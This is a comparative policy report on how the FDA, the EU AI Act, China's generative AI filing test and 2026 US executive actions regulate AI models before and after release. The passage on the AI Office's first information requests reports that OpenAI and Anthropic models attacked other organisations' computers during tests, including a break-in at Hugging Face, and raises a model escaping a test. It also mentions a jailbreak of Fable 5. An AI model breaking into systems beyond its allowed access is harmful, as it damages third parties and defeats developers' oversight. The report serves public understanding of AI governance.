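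Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a stake in the answer, since it advises device makers and proposed the exchange at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024. Still, its point about versions is a good one for models that change every few months.

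However, monitoring is slow to find rare errors. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month, one in 5,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and clinicians review a random 1%. The device makes about 20 such mistakes a month, but the reviewers have only an 18% chance of seeing any of them that month. They would need about 15 months for a 95% chance, and by then the device would have made about 300. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on risky conversations, if they could identify them. For dangers that testers can foresee, 15,000 simulated conversations before sale would give the same 95% chance without exposing any patients.

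It is also unclear whether the industry would accept both parts of the bargain. In earlier comments to the FDA on monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed a one-size-fits-all approach and warned against duplicating existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The 2026 paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The exchange would also weaken the maker's burden of proof, as happened when vaginal mesh stayed on sale for three years while the FDA waited for evidence. An authorisation that expired unless the monitoring results were good enough, much like the dicamba registration, would keep more of the burden on the maker. Even then, the case for the exchange is much stronger for advice about poison ivy than about insulin, because early users would be the ones harmed by any mistake the maker had not looked for.

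## The EU AI Act: from intended purpose to rules for general-purpose models

The FDA can review an AI system only if it is a medical device, whereas the European Union's AI Act covers AI in most industries. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, designed it as a product-safety law that judged each AI system by its intended purpose. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, so a company can now have one set of duties for a model and another for a product built on it.

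### How the CE mark works

Since 1985 the EU has regulated toys, lifts and many other products in the same way. A law sets essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve, such as that small children must not choke on a toy. Standards bodies then work out the technical details. For example, toy testers use a cylinder about as wide as a small child's throat, and a toy for that age fails if one of its parts fits inside. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has recognised, the authorities presume the product meets the requirement. The maker may use another method, but then has to show that the product meets the requirement.

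The maker carries out the conformity assessment itself or, for many riskier products, hires an outside organization, which EU law calls a notified body. The maker then signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the maker's own statement, though shoppers may take it for an official seal of approval.

The method works well when engineers can agree on what to measure, but a standard test for whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly is much harder to write.

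### A law about purposes meets a model without one

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and classed others as high-risk. It required chatbots and deepfakes to be disclosed as artificial. It imposed no new duties on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated at 85% of the total.

A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose, which the provider stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. (The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.) A program that sorts text could therefore be unregulated in a shop's customer service department but high-risk in its personnel department.

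OpenAI had offered its GPT-3 model to developers since 2020. The model could summarise a contract, write a poem or comment on a CV, and OpenAI did not have to name any of these as its intended purpose. If it named none, the model would not be high-risk under the draft Act, and all the duties would fall on whoever later put it to a high-risk use. In November 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and it proposed stating this explicitly in the Act.

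The Council and the European Parliament each ended up with a different answer.

| Text | Which model makers had duties | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Only those offering a system for a high-risk use | Meet the high-risk requirements |
| Council, December 2022 | Those whose general-purpose system might serve a high-risk use | Meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them |
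| Parliament, June 2023 | All makers of "foundation models" | Reduce foreseeable risks before release, involve independent experts, document and register the model |
| Final Act, 2024 | All makers of general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable, also evaluate it, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it |

The Council's version, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, kept the idea of intended purpose but extended it to cover uses a system might serve. Almost any capable chatbot might serve a high-risk use, so its maker would have had to prepare for hiring, exam marking and border control all at once. The maker could avoid this by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

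Parliament's version dropped the link to particular uses and set rules for models themselves, but it gave a small developer much the same duties as OpenAI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. On 9 December negotiators reached a deal that kept binding rules, reserved the heaviest for the most capable models, and let companies use a voluntary code to show that they comply. European Sources Online records that Parliament approved the deal in March 2024 and the Council in May.

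### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in a list, called Annex III, of uses in eight areas:

- **Biometrics:** identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions.
- **Critical infrastructure:** safety functions in traffic, water, gas and electricity.
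- **Education:** admitting students, marking their work, detecting cheating.
- **Employment:** filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal.
- **Essential services:** scoring credit, judging claims for benefits, pricing life and health insurance.
- **Law enforcement:** assessing the reliability of evidence.
- **Migration:** examining asylum applications.
- **Justice and elections:** helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote.

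A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files into folders, unless it profiles people.

Before sale, the provider must identify the risks from both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must use suitable training data, keep technical records, build in automatic logging, write instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The Act gives no numbers for these thresholds. Aviation regulators specify how rare a catastrophic failure must be, but the provider of a hiring system decides how many good applicants the system may wrongly reject, unless a future standard includes a figure.

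After a conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. For AI inside a regulated product, the assessment follows that product's existing procedure. Among the Annex III areas, only biometrics can require assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Under the conditions in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a provider of a biometric system may assess it itself if it fully applies the recognised standards, but must use a notified body if it does not. Providers in the other seven areas assess their own systems, which is closer to how American car makers certify their vehicles than to drug approval.

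### Duties for every model, and more for the largest

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The provider must also tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of freely available open-source models do not have to keep the documentation or inform those firms, unless the model has "systemic risk".

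That term covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

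A developer can make this calculation before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It may then argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones. It can't cite its safeguards as support, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

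The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce risks across the EU; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

These duties are vague. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. Its three chapters cover documentation, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

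A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework stating how it will judge risks and which levels it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It then tests the model, for example with sets of questions, simulated tasks, and experiments on whether the model makes it easier for people to do something dangerous. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company shows it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or cannot find qualified evaluators.

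The company compares the results with the levels it set, leaving a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning and test results by the time the model goes on the market. If the full report isn't ready by then, the company can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 working days. Reports of incidents after release also have deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

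No official has to approve the model. The AI Office can read the report, ask questions and intervene later, but the company does not have to wait for an answer. Even the American rule for new dietary ingredients gives officials 75 days to object before sale.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such codes do not create the presumption of compliance that a recognised standard does.

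The code deals with models that have many uses by calling for tests of abilities that would be dangerous no matter who had them. It leaves more ordinary harms to the high-risk rules, but some harms are covered by neither. If a patient asks a general chatbot how much insulin to take, the chatbot may not be high-risk, because its provider never offered it for medical use, and one wrong dose is hardly a systemic risk. The Act may give the patient no protection beyond a notice that the chatbot is a machine.

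### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot, and a recruitment software firm uses it to build a tool that scores CVs. The chatbot was not high-risk, but filtering job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the recruitment firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chatbot's intended purpose to one on that list. The developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has its duties for the model.

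The recruitment firm might argue that its tool only does preparatory work, since a person makes the final choice. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because scoring people on their work history is normally profiling. The firm will therefore have to carry out the full list of checks. It might find that the chatbot gives lower scores to people with gaps in their careers, which would disadvantage many mothers.

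Finding such a difference takes a lot of data. If the tool rejects 20% of suitable men and 22% of suitable women, the firm needs about 6,500 CVs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The Act does not require a test of that size, and the firm decides how much testing is enough. Employment is one of the seven areas without an outside check, so the firm also assesses the result and attaches the CE mark itself.

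The firm needs the developer's help for some of this. The developer must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the firm access for testing. An employer that buys the finished tool is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

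The Act is less clear about a manager who pastes 200 CVs into the ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Article 25 covers deployers who change a system's purpose, so the employer might become a provider by making this request. Requiring a small shop to write technical documentation for this would be unreasonable. But if the Act does not apply, the shop can rank applicants with a system that nobody has tested for the task, while a firm that sells a tool for the same job has to test it. In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on high-risk classification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

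The recruitment firm may also train the model further on its own CVs. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally makes it the provider of a new *model* only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute. Further training of a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵, the firm would have to do more than 50,000 times as much further training to exceed a third. It is therefore responsible for the hiring tool but almost certainly not for the model.

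### The position in December 2026

The recruitment firm doesn't have to do any of this yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. In July the EU postponed the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. National Law Review confirms that hiring tools are among the Annex III uses.

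The Act treats older systems more leniently, as the United States did in 1976 with devices already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment firm therefore has a reason to start selling its tool before December 2027 and to change it as little as possible afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

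Since 2 December 2026, a new rule in the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be illegal because of a use its maker never intended, which is closer to the American rule on chemicals than to the rest of the AI Act.

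The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were headed "Simple request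 for information", but the Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to answer.

*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from the Swiss news site cash.ch, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

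These incidents exposed a possible gap in the law, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubted the Act applied, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. At that point the Commission had not found an infringement or punished anyone. If the experts are right, the Commission has little power over a model before release, when its developer knows least about what it will do.

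The definition of a model creates another gap. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until August 2027. The Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same large initial training run as one model, because it cannot yet say which changes are big enough to make a new one. A company might therefore release a much-improved version of an older model in late 2026, under a new name, and still have until August 2027 to comply.

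### Does training compute measure danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Developers get more out of the same compute each year, and some models do better by working longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Cohere had an interest in lighter rules, but later models support her point. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the estimate above, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet its developer reported results comparable to those of leading American models.

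A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers. The Commission counts the compute used to produce those answers toward the small model's total if the answers are not public, but it does not count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can thus gain some of the larger one's ability without most of the compute behind it being counted.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations.

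Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is useful as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it fairly easily, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. They agree that regulators should not use compute alone to decide what a developer must do. The Act partly follows this advice, since companies can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. The July 2026 version of the Act still had the original threshold.

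These corrections work better for harmless large models than for dangerous small ones. The developer of a large model has a strong incentive to tell the Commission that the model is not very capable, but the developer of a small one doesn't have to notify anybody or run the tests that might reveal a danger. The Commission, or the panel of scientists that advises it, would have to discover the danger, just as the EPA has to learn of a chemical's use before it can write a rule about that use.

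### Who should do the testing?

Smaller software firms complain that Article 25 gives the hardest work to those who know least about the model. A recruitment firm cannot inspect the training data or retrain the chatbot from scratch, and it may not know when it has taken on the developer's duties. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says this is "not always clear" when a company modifies a model, and suggests settling responsibilities by contract. But a small firm has little power to negotiate with a company the size of Google.

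The case for the rule is that the recruitment firm chooses the use and can see how the tool treats real applicants. Without it, the developer would have to foresee every use of its chatbot, which was the weakness of the Council's 2022 draft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission does not treat every modification as a new model, and its one-third rule spares nearly all downstream firms the duties of a model provider. The Act also lets small companies keep simpler records.

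The 2026 amendments helped a little more by spelling out what the developer must hand over and making a refusal punishable by a fine. But they kept an exception for developers that have "clearly specified" that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. A developer can put that ban in its terms and owe the recruitment firm none of the help that Article 25 otherwise requires when a system changes purpose. A separate clause requires suppliers and high-risk providers to agree in writing on the information they will share, but a developer that forbids the use has little reason to sign such an agreement. Under the Council's draft, a ban on high-risk uses would not have counted if the developer had reason to expect misuse. The final Act has no such condition, although developers know that people use chatbots to read CVs.

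## China: mandatory tests before a generative AI service opens to the public

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it against a list of 31 kinds of harmful or unlawful output and then wait for the government to accept its filing. The list is the same whether people use the chatbot to write poems or to ask about their medicines. In the European Union, a company can put a chatbot on sale without waiting for official approval.

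### Which services need a filing

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, points out that the final text exempts research and internal use, so a developer can train a model, or let its own staff use it, without a filing.

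A draft from April 2023 would have required a security assessment for every public service. The final Article 17 requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the translation by the Library of Congress (2023). The duty thus depends on a service's potential to influence opinion, not its potential to cause injury. In practice, the duty still generally applied to all public-facing generative AI, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

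### From self-test to launch

Article 17 refers to a filing procedure that China created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which companies could complete up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise reports that the CAC has added a second and much stricter procedure for generative AI. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its service or hires an outside body to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and other documents.
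3. It gives officials test accounts. They or their contractors question the service before launch, and may send the company away to retrain the model several times.
4. The provincial office passes the filing up to the national CAC, which publishes the names of accepted services, as the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. For a public chatbot it works much like pre-market approval, because officials can withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. A company cannot formally fail, but it may have to keep adjusting its model and trying again. The CAC doesn't publish the questions its officials ask or the names of the companies it has told to try again.

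The test rules set no deadline for officials. Tech Jack Solutions says that talks before the formal submission add one to three months. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* says the simpler algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days. Both figures are rough estimates from consultancies that sell help with filings.

An app that only calls a model already on the CAC's list can go through a lighter registration with the local office. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a company that writes prompts for a filed model may qualify. A company needs a full filing if it changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or runs an open-source model itself. Registration saves companies from repeating the same tests, but it is based on the assumption that an app will behave much like the model inside it. The FDA, by contrast, wants medical device makers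 to test the finished product.

Companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals were 302 and 105 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The CAC accepted 133 full filings in September and October 2026. These figures are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

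A live service must display the name and number of the filed model it uses. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take down services that skipped the filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

### The test

The test first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, followed on 1 November 2025 with the same main thresholds. Companies that have to pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing.

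The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
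| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions itself and should update them every month. The minimums for each risk add up to only 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. Testers draw two random samples of at least 1,000 questions each. People judge the answers to one sample, and software judges the answers to the other. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Because the questions concentrate on risky subjects, a 10% failure rate does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations would produce an unsafe answer.

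A model could pass this part by refusing every question, so the company also needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, such as attempts to obtain illegal content, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

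Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. The results are invented.

| Test | Sample | Needed to pass | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | 900 or more | 930 | 945 | 940 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | 900 or more | 915 | 935 | 925 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | 285 or more | **282** | 291 | 288 |
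| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | 15 or fewer | 9 | **18** | 12 |

Version 1 fails because it answers three more forbidden questions than the test allows. The company makes the model more cautious. Version 2 then fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions, and version 3 passes.

The standard also covers the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must then check at least 4,000 items from the training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The company must assess the model again after an important update.

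### One list for every use

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act was hard to apply to models with no stated purpose. The Chinese test avoids this problem because it applies to what a model produces, whatever the use. Defamation in a poem, for example, still counts as defamation. Companies therefore don't have to foresee every use, and officials don't have to decide which uses are risky.

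The approach works less well for harms that depend on how a service is used. A slightly wrong number does little damage in a story but could be fatal in advice about insulin. If a service offers medical information, counselling or financial information, the standard requires safeguards suited to the risk, and the company must justify using AI in each field. But assessors only check that the documents describe the safeguards and contain the justification, and don't have to measure how often the medical advice is wrong.

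Inaccuracy and unreliability are among the 31 risks, but each needs only 20 questions. If the company wrote only the minimum number of questions, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of those 40. A chatbot that got all of them wrong would still score about 98% if its other answers were acceptable. If it instead failed every question about other people's rights, such as privacy and health, it could still score about 93%.

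A separate pass mark for each category would prevent this but would require larger samples. With 50 questions on a risk, a tester would draw about 25. Even if all 25 answers were acceptable, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for such questions was below about 11%.

The standard makes one allowance for a model's purpose. A company testing a specialised model may leave out some of the ordinary questions if they fall outside the model's field, but the model must then refuse questions on those subjects. A company can therefore limit a model to engineering instead of training it to discuss history acceptably.

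### Dangerous abilities

None of the 31 risks concerns a model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an expert design a weapon. The EU expects developers of the most capable models to test for these. A Chinese company's test questions might include a request for a bomb recipe, since promoting terrorism and endangering health are on the list. Such a question would show whether the model answers a direct request, but not whether a persistent user could get the recipe another way or how much the recipe would help them. A 95% refusal rate is also too low for requests to help make a nerve agent, even if it is tolerable for requests to write insults.

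The 2024 document did advise companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It didn't require tests for these dangers, and the 2025 standard left the passage out. The 2025 standard adds rules on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and on models that run on phones.

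Other changes in 2025 did not add a test of dangerous abilities before release. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's rules, describes a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, which stresses ethics and risk monitoring, and draft ethics rules that would require expert review of some research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. Guidance on emergencies tells companies to report certain serious incidents immediately, for example if they affect more than 10,000 users. The CAC's announcement of November 2026 mentions newer kinds of service, including one that imitates human interaction, but no new kind of test.

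China could add such tests more easily than a country without a filing system, because its officials already get access to public services before launch. But a powerful model used only for research or internally would still be exempt until its developer offered it to the public.

### Safety or censorship?

The official aims of the Interim Measures include promoting the "healthy development" of generative AI, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting people's rights (Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*). Much of the test fits these aims. Many governments would object to a chatbot that defames people, reveals private information or discriminates by ethnicity.

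Critics regard the system as an extension of Chinese censorship, and the rules support this view. Only services that could influence opinion have to file, and the list of risks begins with subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Models must answer questions about China's history and political system, so a company can't avoid these subjects entirely, but the answers must still avoid the listed risks. A model can fail for harming the national image if it answers frankly about a massacre by the state, and can pass if it gives the official account. The test serves both safety and censorship, and a company's overall score doesn't show which kind of question its model failed.

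### Do the tests change how models behave?

Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than foreign ones. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, refusal rates on the study's 145 questions were 30% to 60% for Chinese models and 0% to 3% for Western ones.

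In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated what triggers these refusals by giving ten models requests that were identical except for the country involved. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused help with organising people more often than help with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain this pattern, which matches earlier research on how Chinese censors treat social media.

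But Liu and colleagues warn that comparing models by country cannot show what regulation caused, because the models also differ in their training data and design. Training data alone may account for part of the difference. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

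In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions based on the Chinese requirements. Language models judged the answers and agreed with legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, Alibaba's Qwen3 98%, and Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, 73.2%. Chinese models did better on average than foreign ones, mainly on questions about the constitution and socialist core values.

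Some foreign models also reach the threshold, so a good score is weak evidence that the Chinese test changed a model. The gap on ideological questions is stronger evidence. The strongest would come from comparing the same model before and after its filing, with training data and design held constant, but this would require access to the version the company first submitted.

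## The United States in 2026: government review before release without an approval law

No American statute lets officials block the release of a general-purpose model until they are satisfied with it, as Chinese officials can with chatbots. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Yet in 2026 federal officials examined several models before release, asked one developer to limit a launch, and used export law against another, which then withdrew its two newest models.

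### The order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials had been considering a government check on such models before release, and an early draft order would have made the check mandatory. President Trump was due to sign a later draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

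Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the abandoned draft nearly identical, but that draft had asked developers for 90 days' access to their models and the signed order asks for at most 30. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review:

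1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners who will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no passing score and does not say what happens if officials find a danger. It states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The arrangement is weaker than even the notification rule for new dietary ingredients.

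The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the benchmark is secret, so developers will have to ask the government whether a model qualifies, and that the order does not define "trusted partners". The NSA makes the designation, while the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses the government's civilian centre for testing AI, has only a consulting role.

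The administration wanted to protect American computer systems without slowing the industry. The order attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but says that advanced models raise new national security considerations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists protecting critical infrastructure as an aim. Early access could help, because a bank or hospital that gets a powerful model first can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers use the model to look for them.

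Critics objected for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the structure but thought the review should be mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the review relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use its say in who gets early access against companies it was in conflict with.

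### Eighteen days under export control

Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

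Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

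Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic believed the government had acted because it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

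A standard of no jailbreaks at all would be impossible to meet, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Testers can measure how often known tricks work, but they cannot show that nobody will find a new one. A usable standard would have to specify how much effort a jailbreak must take and how much harm it may allow.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had not previously treated access to a model as an export. Specialists told Reuters that customers use such models remotely and that export rules do not control remote use.

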